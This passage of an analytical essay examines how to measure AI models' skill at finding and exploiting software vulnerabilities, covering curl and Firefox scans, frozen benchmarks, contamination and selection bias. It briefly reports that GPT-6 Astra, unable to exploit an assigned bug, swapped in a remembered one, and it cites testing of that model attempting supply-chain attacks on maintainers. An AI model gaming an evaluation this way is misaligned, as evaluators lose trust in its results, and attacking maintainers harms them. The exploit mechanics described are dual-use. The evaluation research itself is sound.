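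So the code still had flaws to find. AISLE, Zeropath and Codex Security had also missed most of the 21 during months of scanning, so missing them doesn't make Mythos worse than those tools. But a strong model searching thoroughly should have caught more than one of the 22, so either the model was weaker than Anthropic suggested or the search was less thorough than the report implied.

Two details suggest that the search had gaps. The report listed HTTP/2, a widely used web protocol, among the areas covered and recorded zero memory-safety vulnerabilities, which are errors in how a program handles memory. But at least five of the 21 were *use-after-free* errors, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, and three of those five were in the HTTP/2 code. The report also called it unlikely that anyone would find flaws in the main code for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web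 traffic. Four of the nine September vulnerabilities involve certificates or other parts of TLS, though mostly in less common configurations.

October's high-severity flaw is one of the three in HTTP/2. In *A UAF turned RCE*, Stenberg (2026) describes how a malicious server can trigger it during an upload. The server stalls the upload, returns part of a response and then cancels the transfer while leaving the connection open. curl frees its record of the transfer but keeps a pointer to it, and server data can then end up in the freed memory. Under very specific conditions, the attacker can run code on the victim's machine. This was curl's first high-severity flaw since October 2023 (The Hacker News, *curl Patches HTTP/2 Upload Flaw After PoC Demonstrates Client-Side Code Execution*, 2026).

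Luna Tong of Anthropic found this flaw with OSS Scanner, the company's scanning service for open-source projects. Stenberg doesn't think Anthropic officially says which model the service uses. A newer model, a better harness or more attempts could explain the discovery.

#### Mythos 0, AISLE 29

In August, curl came close to a direct comparison between AI systems. On August 24, Stenberg wrote that Mythos was reporting nothing more and that Codex Security's list was empty. AISLE then ran its own system and filed 29 reports, six of which curl accepted as low-severity vulnerabilities. In *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, Fort (2026) presents this as a six-to-zero win for AISLE, his employer. He points out that Stenberg had published the zero result before AISLE started, so AISLE couldn't have picked a convenient comparison afterwards.

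But Stenberg's words suggest that the team had been running Mythos and fixing what it found. Any tool will score zero on code once people have fixed everything it can find there. The result does show that AISLE's system can find bugs that Mythos misses. Testing the reverse would require running Mythos on code that had been cleaned the same way with AISLE's system, but not with Mythos.

#### A stricter standard in November

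The November scan shows how changes in grading can affect a count of vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the curl team confirmed only five (11%) of the 45 claimed vulnerabilities. It classed 36 (80%) as ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports it had received earlier in the year. But by November the team had become stricter about what it classed as a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities in May.

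Regardless of this standard, 41 of the 45 claims in November and 2 of the 5 in May pointed to a real fault. Counting the other bugs as well, the May scan found about 22 faults and the November scan found at least 41, and the team had not yet analyzed another 23 bugs reported in November. The later scan therefore found roughly two to three times as many faults, even though the maintainers had fixed hundreds of bugs in between. New code will have added some of these faults, since curl 8.22.0 alone included 525 commits.

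Later scans of curl will also have a contamination problem. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, announced that from October 26 curl would handle low- and medium-severity vulnerability reports in public. A model with internet access can now read about bugs that are still in the code it is searching.

### Estimating how many bugs remain

The later finds revive the old question of whether bugs are sparse or dense. Aitel and Geer (2025) explain in *AI and Secure Code Generation* that fixing one bug is a real improvement if a program has six, but changes nothing if it has 6,000. Density also matters when comparing models, because a few hundred fixes would use up much of a sparse supply of bugs but hardly affect a dense one, unless they removed most of the easy bugs.

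One way to tell is to check whether the rate of reports falls over time, as it did for the old vulnerabilities in Ozment and Schechter's study of OpenBSD. Those were found slowly, with half taking at least 2.6 years.

This method works only if people search about as hard, and with about the same tools, throughout the period, which is clearly not true of curl in 2026. Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) puts the rate of security reports in late May at twice that of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. His weekly report of October 24, 2026 describes about ten new reports a day, and thirteen more confirmed vulnerabilities only ten days after the previous release. The rise may reflect only the extra searching. The drop from 18 vulnerabilities in June to 9 in September is not good evidence of depletion either, because the maintainers took July off and accepted no vulnerability reports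 that month, according to Stenberg's blog.

*Capture–recapture* doesn't need a trend over time. Biologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake: they catch some, mark them, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For bugs, two testers search the same snapshot independently and compare lists:

estimated total = (first tester's finds × second tester's finds) / finds they share

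Suppose one model finds 30 bugs, another finds 20, and 10 are on both lists. The second model found a third of the first model's bugs, so its 20 bugs are probably about a third of the total, which would be about 60. The two models have found 40 different bugs between them, so about 20 remain.

The estimate is too low if the models tend to miss the same bugs. Suppose a program has 100 bugs, and each model has a 75% chance of finding any one of 40 of them but no chance of finding the other 60. On average, each model finds 30 bugs and both models find 22.5 of the same bugs, so the formula estimates a total of 40. The estimate leaves out all 60 hard bugs, but the large overlap makes it look reliable. Models trained on similar data or run in similar harnesses may well miss the same bugs. If the models tend to find different kinds of bugs, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.

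Something like the shared blind spot appeared in August, when AISLE filed its 29 reports after Mythos, Zeropath and Codex Security all had nothing left to report. The lack of further findings from those three tools was poor evidence that the code was clean.

The formula can't be applied to the published curl scans. The maintainers fix bugs after each scan, so the next tool can't find them again and the overlap is close to zero. Duplicate reports can't replace the missing overlap, because the slides for Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) attribute them to several people running the same tools, who are hardly independent testers. A usable estimate would require different systems to scan the same frozen commit, with duplicates kept in the count.

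The dense view currently looks more plausible for minor flaws in curl, because so many turned up in code that had been there for years. Serious flaws seem sparser. Stenberg notes in his slides that new findings tend to be less serious, and curl has had only one high-severity flaw in three years, despite all the searching. If serious flaws are sparse and minor ones dense, fixing a handful of serious ones will distort a later count of high-severity bugs far more than a count of all bugs.

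## Fixed sets of known bugs

After maintainers patch a bug, the old, vulnerable version of the code still exists. Testers can give that version to every new model, and a model that finds the bug doesn't lower the scores of later models. AI companies use several tests of this kind to compare models.

Unlike the Firefox and curl searches, most of these tests measure whether a model can trigger or exploit a bug after being told where it is or roughly what is wrong. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the model would have found the bugs without help.

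### How to build a frozen test

CyberGym is a set of 1,507 past vulnerabilities in open-source software. For each one, it includes the program as it was just before and just after the patch. The model gets the unpatched code and a short description of the weakness, and must write a *proof of concept*, an input that triggers the bug and crashes the program. The grader runs this input on both versions. The model succeeds if only the unpatched version crashes, because a crash in both means the input has triggered some other bug.

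This makes grading automatic, so a change in reviewers' standards, like the one at curl in November, can't affect the score. But the two versions should differ only by one patch. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of check on Firefox with builds from two different releases. Each release fixes many bugs, so an input that triggered the wrong bug could also crash only the older build. The team used an AI agent and manual inspection to remove duplicate exploits, which would catch some of these mistakes.

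Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives CyberGym results for three models, each with one attempt per task. Mythos Preview scored 83%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67% and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65%. With 1,507 tasks, the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 1.5 percentage points. The 2-point gap between Opus and Sonnet could therefore be due to chance, but the 16-point gap between Mythos Preview and Opus is too large for that.

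### Firefox 147: 90 times better or four times?

During its February search, Opus 4.6 found many ways to crash Firefox 147's JavaScript engine. Anthropic later sorted the crashes into 50 categories and used them in a test where the model being tested had to turn one of the crashes into an exploit that ran arbitrary code. Anthropic ran five attempts for each category, 250 in all, and told the model each time which category to start from. The test used the JavaScript engine alone, without the full browser's sandbox and other defenses.

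Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit in 181 of 250 attempts (72.4%) and gained partial control in another 29. Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, and its reported rate in the formal test is 0.8%. Mythos Preview's success rate was therefore about 90 times higher.

But almost all the successful attempts used the same two bugs, whichever category the model started from. When Anthropic repeated the test without the crashes from those two bugs, Mythos Preview's success rate reportedly fell to 4.4%. It exploited four different bugs altogether, while Opus 4.6 exploited one. The newer model had 90 times as many successful attempts but exploited only four times as many bugs, because the number of successful attempts mostly measures how reliably each model can exploit the two easiest bugs.

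Sonnet 4.6 did better after Anthropic removed the two easiest bugs. From reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that Sonnet identified them as the most promising but couldn't finish an exploit for either. Once they were gone, it worked on other bugs and had more success. Removing a bug can therefore raise the score if a model can choose which bug to work on, although it could only lower the score if each bug contributed to the total separately.

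### The same patches for several models

Xiao and colleagues tested several Claude models on 18 recent N-days in Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 in the Windows kernel. The models received the patch or a comparison of the code before and after it, much as an attacker would on the day of the fix. Each model had three attempts per bug in the same harness, and each Firefox attempt had a budget of three million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes).

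| Task | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger the Firefox bug | 11 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
| Write a Firefox exploit | 2 | 8 |
| Trigger the Windows bug | 15 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Write a Windows exploit | 0 | 8 |

Mythos Preview was only slightly ahead at triggering bugs, and with so few bugs the difference could be due to chance. It was much further ahead at writing exploits. Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion about the model from other evidence.

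In the Firefox test, a model could try to exploit only the bugs it had first triggered. Mythos Preview triggered 14 bugs and exploited 8 of them (57%), while Opus 4.8 triggered 11 and exploited 2 (18%). Mythos Preview's success rate was therefore 3.1 times that of Opus 4.8, although it exploited 4 times as many bugs.

Counting a bug as triggered if any of three attempts succeeds also hides differences in reliability. A model that succeeds in 50% of attempts has an 87.5% chance of triggering a bug at least once in three attempts, and a model that succeeds in 95% is almost certain to. The second model is nearly twice as reliable, but its count would be only about a seventh higher. Xiao and colleagues reran three of the models on the Firefox bugs with 50 attempts per bug. Mythos Preview triggered seven of the 18 bugs in every attempt, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one.

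### OpenAI's Linux kernel set

OpenAI's Linux kernel comparison, in which GPT-6 Cyber exploited 948 vulnerabilities and GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166, may not have used a fixed set of bugs. OpenAI's own agents had found the vulnerabilities in the kernel; they were not a collection of past, patched bugs.

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents picked 5,034 places in the Linux kernel's code that looked risky, covering about 2.8 million lines, or 7% of the kernel. They found 2,308 possible vulnerabilities there and reproduced 1,724 of them in an isolated environment. They then wrote 1,169 exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the machine. Some exploits used the same vulnerability, so the final count is 948 vulnerabilities.

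Both models used the same harness, but what the comparison measures depends on where Sol started:

- If Sol received the same 1,724 reproduced vulnerabilities, the set was frozen. Sol exploited 9.6% of them and GPT-6 Cyber exploited 55%.
- If Sol ran the whole pipeline, it also had to find the vulnerabilities. Suppose it reproduced half as many, 862. It would then have exploited 19% of them, so GPT-6 Cyber would be twice as good at finding vulnerabilities and 2.9 times as good at exploiting them.

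The second reading seems more likely, because OpenAI discusses the results under the heading "Stronger models find more vulnerabilities".

Reports also disagree about which model produced the exploits. OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026) names GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber, while Bot Mutiny attributes the 948 exploits to GPT-6 Cyber. OpenNET is probably mistaken, because the other Russian report mentions an unreleased model specialized for security. That fits GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released the day after it published the Linux results.

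The count also depends heavily on the system's defenses. According to OpenNET, the exploits worked on typical Linux systems with common protections switched on. In the more restricted setup of Google's kernelCTF hacking competition, only 21 of the exploits for taking control succeeded. This is another reason to record the configuration along with the code.

If OpenAI keeps the old kernel and the 1,724 reproduced vulnerabilities, it has a large fixed set for testing future models. However, those models' training data may include the patches.

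### Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test

Anthropic also regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service. The model starts from one of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in outside data, and tries to cause the most serious crash it can, without being given a known bug to reproduce. Anthropic grades the result from 1, a basic crash, to 5, full control over what the program does next.

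With one run per entry point, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached level 1 about 150 to 175 times, level 2 about 100 times, and level 3 only once. Mythos Preview had 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2, a few at levels 3 and 4, and ten at level 5, all in fully patched programs. It caused a little over twice as many minor crashes as either older model and also reached levels 4 and 5, which neither of them had reached.

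This test is closer to a real search than CyberGym is, because nobody tells the model what is wrong. Unlike CyberGym, though, it can be affected by depletion. Open-source projects change constantly, and if Anthropic updated them between runs, Mythos Preview's gain may look smaller than it was.

### When the model has already read about the bug

A fixed set of known bugs becomes more contaminated as later models train on the published patches. Anthropic's comparison on Firefox 147 largely avoided this problem because its staff were already using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, the day Firefox 148 came out with the fixes. The training data for a model trained in 2027 could include a great deal about those crashes.

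Contamination also matters less if the testers give every model the patch. All the models in Xiao and colleagues' study could see where the bug was, so remembering its location would not have helped, although remembering a published exploit would have. For Windows, the team used only vulnerabilities that postdated every model's knowledge cutoff.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, the general model from which it made GPT-6 Cyber, on both older and newer vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the original report, and the security company Penligent lists the scores:

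| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, known vulnerabilities | 78.5% | 100.0% |
| OpenAI's internal set, vulnerabilities disclosed June–August 2026 | about 11% | 39.0% |

Both tests measure whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. Astra scored 61 points lower on the newer test than on ExploitBench, and Sol scored about 67 points lower. Memorized answers may explain part of these drops, but the newer test contains different vulnerabilities, which may be harder to exploit. By the summer of 2026, developers had been using AI to remove vulnerabilities for months, so the ones that people were still discovering may have been unusually difficult. We therefore can't infer from the drops how much of the ExploitBench scores came from memory.

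Comparing the two models within each set is safer. On ExploitBench, Astra's score was 1.27 times Sol's, and the ratio couldn't have been higher because Astra scored 100%. On the newer vulnerabilities, Astra's score was about 3.5 times Sol's. The second ratio is better evidence of the gain, since neither model should have seen those vulnerabilities in training and both had plenty of room to improve.

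Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives direct evidence that Astra sometimes used its memory. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned vulnerability, remembered a different known one in the same software and used that instead. Frozen sets are particularly at risk of this because an old version of a program usually contains many vulnerabilities that have since become public. Assigning only newly disclosed bugs doesn't prevent it, so the grader has to check which bug the exploit uses.

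Astra also found two previously unknown vulnerabilities during OpenAI's tests. An attacker could use these just as well as the assigned ones, but a success that relies on them doesn't measure the skill the test was designed for. Testers should count such successes separately for both old and new models.

Testers could estimate the effect of memory by sorting similar vulnerabilities into those made public before both models' training cutoffs, between the two cutoffs, and after both. If the newer model's lead is much larger in the middle group than in the last one, memory probably explains part of that lead. The groups would need to be equally difficult, which testers could check with a third model whose cutoff came before any of the vulnerabilities became public.

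### When scores reach the top

*Saturation* means that models score too close to a test's maximum for their scores to distinguish them. When CyberGym was new, the best combination of model and harness without extended reasoning used Claude Sonnet 4 and scored 17.9%. GPT-5 scored 7.7% without extended reasoning and 22.0% with it. By June 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 81.8% and GPT-5.5-Cyber 85.6%, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Find and Patch Vulnerabilities Faster*, which takes the scores from OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026).

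A perfect model would score only 1.17 times as high as GPT-5.5-Cyber, however much better it was at finding bugs in real software. Saturation therefore understates the newer model's gain, as depletion does on a live target, because older models have already found most of the bugs the newer one could find.

Comparing failure rates helps for a while. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the CyberGym failure rate roughly halved, from 33% to 17%. But as failures become rare, a larger share of them may come from faulty tasks that no model can solve.

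Anthropic has seen the same problem on Cybench, a set of puzzles from security competitions. Mythos Preview solved all 35 puzzles in the company's version in all ten attempts. Anthropic also found that its grader had marked some correct answers as wrong, so its corrected results may differ from those published earlier. Readers who compare a new score with an old one could mistake the effect of this correction for an improvement in the model.

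Anthropic now gives more weight to tasks on real software than to fixed tests. This is a sensible response to saturation, but it brings back the changing targets that made the Firefox and curl counts hard to interpret.

### The same bugs with a different setup

Even a test that isn't saturated can give inconsistent results if testers keep the same bugs but change everything else. ExploitGym contains 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, Google's V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. In its first published results, GPT-5.5 wrote working exploits for 120 of them, or 13.4%. OpenAI later reported 25.95% for the same model.

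| Announcement in 2026 | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| June | GPT-5.5: 25.95% | GPT-5.5-Cyber: 39.5% |
| September | GPT-5.6 Sol: 30.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 42.4% |
| November | GPT-5.6 Cyber: 32.1% | GPT-6 Cyber: 48.5% |

The second model is clearly ahead in each row, but scores from different rows can't be compared reliably. GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 7.4 points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber. It may have been worse at writing exploits, but a change in the harness, the budget, the set of tasks or the security protections could also explain the drop. ExploitGym lets testers vary the protections, and doing so made a large difference in the Linux results. So the safest comparisons are between models that the same team ran together, even if the vulnerabilities are years old.

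### Who found the bugs in the set?

A frozen set can include only bugs that someone has already found. In the invented codebase, which has 100 easy and 100 hard bugs, the old model found 80 easy bugs and 5 hard ones. If testers built a frozen set from those 85 and ran each model on it once, with the same probabilities as before, the old model would find about 64 on average, because it would miss some bugs that it found by luck in the first search. The new model would find 77.5 on average.

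| Bugs in the frozen set | Old model's finds | New model's finds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 85 | 125 | 1.47 |
| The 85 the old model found | 64.25 | 77.5 | 1.21 |
| The 125 the new model found | 77.5 | 99.25 | 1.28 |

Both smaller sets understate the gain, because any search finds easy bugs more readily than hard ones, and the two models differ least on easy bugs. Skipping the rerun and using the old model's original score of 85 would be worse still, because the new model's 77.5 would then look like a decline.

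The grading method also limits which bugs a set can include. If the grader only detects crashes, the set has to leave out bugs that never cause one, such as a program accepting a certificate it should reject. A model that was unusually good at finding such bugs would get no credit for it.

Choosing bugs by a neutral rule doesn't fully solve the problem. Xiao and colleagues selected their Firefox bugs by component, release and how long the fix had been public, without regard to who had found them. But 15 of the 18 came from Firefox 148, the release in which Mozilla fixed most of the bugs that Opus 4.6 had found in February. Opus had also begun its search in the JavaScript engine, the component that the selected bugs came from. Opus 4.6 may therefore have found many of the bugs that the team used to compare newer Claude models.

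## Running older models on the newer target

A frozen set of old bugs gradually becomes too easy and too well known. Testers can avoid both problems by choosing a current target and running the older model on it alongside the new one. This is one half of cross-application. The Firefox searches didn't include it, so they don't show how many bugs the previous model would have found in the version that the new model searched.

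How informative the result is depends on how the testers chose the target. Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, uses current software and devices as targets, without knowing in advance which bugs they contain. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, several other groups ran older models on bugs that Mythos had already found, which favored Mythos.

### FrontierCyber and its snapshots

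Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a test in which each challenge gives a model a real system, such as a phone, a database or an image library, and a goal, such as reading a protected file. Irregular plants no bugs and doesn't tell the model where to look. The model proves its success by recovering a hidden string that it can get only by reaching the goal.

Real systems change, so Irregular ties every result to a snapshot. The snapshot records the list of challenges, each system's version and setup, the goals, the model's starting access, tools and budget, the success checks, the scoring rules and the date. Most challenges use current builds and are meant to test vulnerability discovery. Others use an older build with a known vulnerability to test whether a model can exploit it.

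Irregular allows comparisons only between models that ran on the same snapshot at the same time. Under this rule, a June run of one model is not comparable to a September run of another, even if both used the same snapshot.

The models need to run at the same time because people may have learned more about the recorded software between June and September, even though the software itself hasn't changed. Someone may have published a vulnerability in one of the recorded versions, or a technique or tool that makes attacking it routine.

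Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a case where this took less than an hour. Sol had to break out of a sandboxed program. In the project's source repository, it found a bug fix that developers had merged 55 minutes before the test began. Sol treated the fix as a possible clue to a security hole still open in the installed version, and built a working exploit from it. If the test had begun an hour earlier, the installed version would have been the same, but the clue wouldn't have existed. The fix came out in a new release four days later, so a test on that release would probably have been harder again.

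Information like this can reach a model through the internet during the test or through its training data. Running both models on the same day gives them access to the same pages, but it doesn't remove contamination from training data. Using current builds reduces that problem, because vendors have usually patched the bugs that are public.

The rule also matters less when an old model works offline on an old build, because it should do about as well in September as in June, apart from chance.

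### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the same snapshot

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results for two OpenAI models on one snapshot of 226 challenges. Sol solved 34 and Astra solved 86.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | 4.5 |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | 2.0 |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | 2.3 |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | – |
| All challenges | 15% | 38% | 2.5 |

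The overall gap is much too large to be due to chance. Depletion and new code can't explain it either, because both models faced the same systems. OpenAI also gives Irregular's estimate that a successful solution cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per token.

The difficulty bands are less informative. Irregular predicts how hard a challenge will be from features such as the programming language, how closely people have already examined the code and how many steps an attack will probably need. Yet Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The predictions were evidently rough, so the results by band don't show that Astra's gain is concentrated on easy targets. The Elite band had only seven challenges and neither model solved any, so it gives no information about the gain.

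Irregular also reports that Astra found and exploited several zero-days that Sol did not identify. It could make that comparison only because it had run Sol on the same systems. Without such a run, a list of the new model's finds can be misleading, as the previous generation shows. *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which Irregular published when GPT-5.5 came out, covers two other sets of tests but not FrontierCyber. Irregular later ran GPT-5.5 on FrontierCyber for comparison with Sol and found that GPT-5.5 also discovered the most severe of Sol's zero-days. Without that run, those zero-days would have looked like evidence that Sol had a new capability.

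In that comparison, according to OpenAI, Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (9.6%) and GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 205 (5.4%). The totals differ because some devices weren't available for every run. With so few successes, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance, which fits Irregular's description of Sol as only slightly stronger.

### Did FrontierCyber get easier over the summer?

Sol appears in both of Irregular's comparisons, first against GPT-5.5 and then against Astra. If everything else had stayed the same, the change in Sol's score would measure drift.

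| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | By July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all challenges | 19 of 197 (10%) | 34 of 226 (15%) |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 5 of 44 (11%) | 14% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 10 of 77 (13%) | 15% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 4 of 67 (6%) | 17% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0 of 9 | 0 of 7 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 28% | 27% |
| Atomic, network attacks | 98% | 94% |
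| Atomic, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 91% | 85% |
| Atomic, evading detection | 56% | 51% |

Sol's success rate on FrontierCyber was 1.6 times as high in September as in the earlier report, with most of the change in the Hard band. Comparing Astra's September rate with Sol's earlier one would therefore overstate the gain, giving a ratio of 3.9 instead of the 2.5 found when both models are tested on the same snapshot. Depletion in Firefox had the opposite effect.

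But the two sets of challenges differ, and Irregular doesn't say how many they share. Suppose the September set consisted of the original 197 plus 29 new ones, and Sol again solved 19 of the originals. It would have solved 15 of the 29 new ones, or 52%, which is implausible unless the new ones were unusually easy. Irregular may have replaced or updated many more than 29 challenges, or some of the original ones may have become easier. Chance could also account for part of the rise. If each challenge counts as an independent trial, a difference this large would arise about one time in ten with no real change.

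Other conditions changed as well:

- In September the models had no public internet access, whereas in the earlier round Sol had seen a fix less than an hour old. This should have lowered its score, if it had any effect.
- The earlier scores come from whichever harness worked best. The September report doesn't say how Irregular chose the harness.
- OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) distinguishes a July version of Sol from a more capable August version. Irregular's reports don't specify which one it tested in September.

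Sol's averages on the other two suites, CyScenarioBench and the Atomic suite, fell by 1 to 6 percentage points. CyScenarioBench consists of long simulated attacks and the Atomic suite of short, self-contained tasks, so neither depends on the latest state of real software in the way FrontierCyber does. A stronger version of Sol, a better harness or a larger budget would probably have raised at least some of those averages too, so the rise on FrontierCyber is more likely due to different challenges, real drift or chance. Irregular could separate these three explanations by publishing Sol's results on the challenges that appeared in both rounds with identical builds.

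### Looking for the bugs that Mythos found

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 described specific bugs the model had found, some of which had survived for decades in heavily used software. Outsiders without access to Mythos could use these bugs as a different kind of target, by giving older models the code from before each fix and checking whether they found the same bug. Models trained before the announcement couldn't have memorized the answers, so contamination is less of a concern than in most tests on known bugs.

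In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) ran the most controlled version of this experiment. They chose six bugs, one each in the operating systems OpenBSD, FreeBSD and Linux, and three in FFmpeg, a video-processing program. They gave each of three models three attempts per bug, with the file or files containing the bug and tools for reading the code. The instructions didn't mention the bug, and the models had no internet access.

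GPT-5.5 found the assigned bug in 5 of its 18 attempts, a model listed as Claude Opus 4.7 in 1, and Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in none. GPT-5.5 found the FreeBSD bug in all three attempts and one of the FFmpeg bugs twice. No model found the OpenBSD or Linux bug.

Together the models proposed 53 possible flaws, mostly plausible ones elsewhere in the file, but David and Gervais counted only the bug that Mythos had found. Two of the six bugs are in the same FFmpeg file, and in one attempt GPT-5.5 reported the one it wasn't being tested on, which counted as a failure. The rule is reasonable for a test of rediscovery, but a model that found some other serious bug in the file would also score zero.

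Three attempts are too few to show that a model can't find a bug. A model that succeeds 63% of the time fails three times in a row about one time in twenty. A model with a 1% chance per attempt has only a 3% chance of success in three attempts but is almost certain to succeed at least once in a thousand. Anthropic found the OpenBSD bug in a search of about a thousand runs. Those runs covered much more than one file, so they can't be used to calculate Mythos's success rate on that file. David and Gervais also had no Mythos result from their own harness for comparison. They conclude that the public evidence doesn't separate the model's ability from the search method and budget.

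The paper's "Claude Opus 4.7" may also be an older model. Its listed identifier, claude-opus-4-20250514, belongs to Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025. If the identifier is right, the score of 1 in 18 comes from a model about a year old at the time of the experiment, not from Opus 4.7. Kimi K2's identifier also points to a preview from the summer of 2025. The difference between 5 and 1 could then reflect a year of progress rather than a difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's current models.

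Mistakes like this are hard to correct later because companies withdraw old models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Sonnet 4, whose identifier carries the same date, as retired on June 15, 2026. In November the company announced that it would also retire Claude Opus 4.5. Testers who want an older model's result on a new target have to test the model before the company retires it.

### How much does it help to point at the code?

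AISLE, the security startup that had also scanned curl, reported much better results for small models. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving eight models only the function that contained the FreeBSD bug, with some context about how the program used it. All eight found the bug. On the OpenBSD bug, one of the eight worked out the whole chain of errors and another worked out part of it. The OpenBSD instructions included a hint about the kind of arithmetic error to consider.

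Fort acknowledges the objection that Mythos had to search whole programs, and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an autonomous search. When AISLE gave six of the models the patched FreeBSD function in a follow-up test, three still reported a vulnerability every time. This raises another doubt about the results, because a model that reports a vulnerability whether or not one exists will appear to find every bug that testers show it.

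Kimi K2's results show how much the starting point can matter. It found the FreeBSD bug when AISLE gave it the function, but missed it in all three attempts when David and Gervais gave it the files, almost 3,000 lines in total. The harness and possibly the version of the model also differed between the two tests. Kimi K2 was also one of the three models that rejected the corrected code.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tests the effect more directly. Semgrep, which makes code-scanning software, ran each model eight times on the whole file and eight times on the single function. The table counts the runs in which a model's main finding was the right bug, or at least part of it.

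| Bug | Code shown | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | Whole file | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| FreeBSD | One function | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| OpenBSD | Whole file | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenBSD | One function | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Opus 4.6 succeeded in every run when it searched a single function and in none when it searched the whole file. The OpenBSD figures overstate performance, because only one of the sixteen successful runs identified all three parts of the bug. The whole-file figures slightly understate it, because Opus 4.6 reached the right FreeBSD function in seven runs, but only after first reporting something else.

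A harness can do much of this narrowing without help from anyone who knows the answer. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes asking the model to divide a file into pieces and then starting a separate agent on each piece. For FreeBSD this produced 42 pieces, one of which was the vulnerable function. With this method, Opus 4.6 found both the FreeBSD and the OpenBSD bug in all three runs. GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD bug every time but never the OpenBSD one. Neither model fully reproduced the bugs Mythos found in FFmpeg or wolfSSL, an encryption library.

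AISLE's *System Over Model* goes further and reports that small models detected the FreeBSD bug in repeated tests of a tool designed to scan an entire codebase without hand-picked excerpts. That answers the objection for the FreeBSD bug, which is fairly simple. For OpenBSD, AISLE reports only possible new bugs.

AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc Security all sell security tools, so they have a commercial interest in showing that the system around a model matters more than the model. Their results still support the limited conclusion that Opus 4.6, an older model, could find at least two of the bugs in Anthropic's announcement if someone chose the right file and used a good harness. The tests don't show how many false alarms a search of every file would produce, which matters a great deal to the people who have to check the reports.

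### When one model's results choose the target

Better harnesses and more attempts would not make these tests neutral, because the list contains only bugs that Mythos found. This bias appears even when two models are equally good. Suppose a program has 100 memory bugs and 100 logic bugs. In one attempt, model A finds each memory bug with probability 60% and each logic bug with probability 10%. For model B, these probabilities are reversed. Each model finds 70 bugs on average.

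Now suppose testers divide the bugs into those that A found in its first search and those it missed, and run both models again.

| Bugs in the test | Model A's finds | Model B's finds |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 70 | 70 |
| The 70 that A found | 37 | 12 |
| The 130 that A missed | 33 | 58 |

A looks three times as good as B when both are tested on the bugs A found, but B looks nearly twice as good when both are tested on the bugs A missed. The distortion is worse if the testers don't rerun A, because A then scores 70 out of 70 on the first test and 0 out of 130 on the second.

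The Mythos experiments are of the first kind, with no rerun. Mythos scores 100% by definition, including any bugs it found by luck. In the earlier example of easy and hard bugs, the old model would find 77.5 of the 125 bugs that the new model found. Crediting the new model with all 125 gives a ratio of 1.61, compared with a true gain of 1.47. Anthropic chose some of the most impressive bugs to describe, which probably increased the bias. It stresses that many of Mythos's finds are subtle and ten or twenty years old.

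An older model's success on such a list is therefore more informative than its failure. Opus 4.6 finding the OpenBSD bug shows that the bug isn't beyond models of that generation, whereas another model may miss it because testers picked a bug that suited Mythos.

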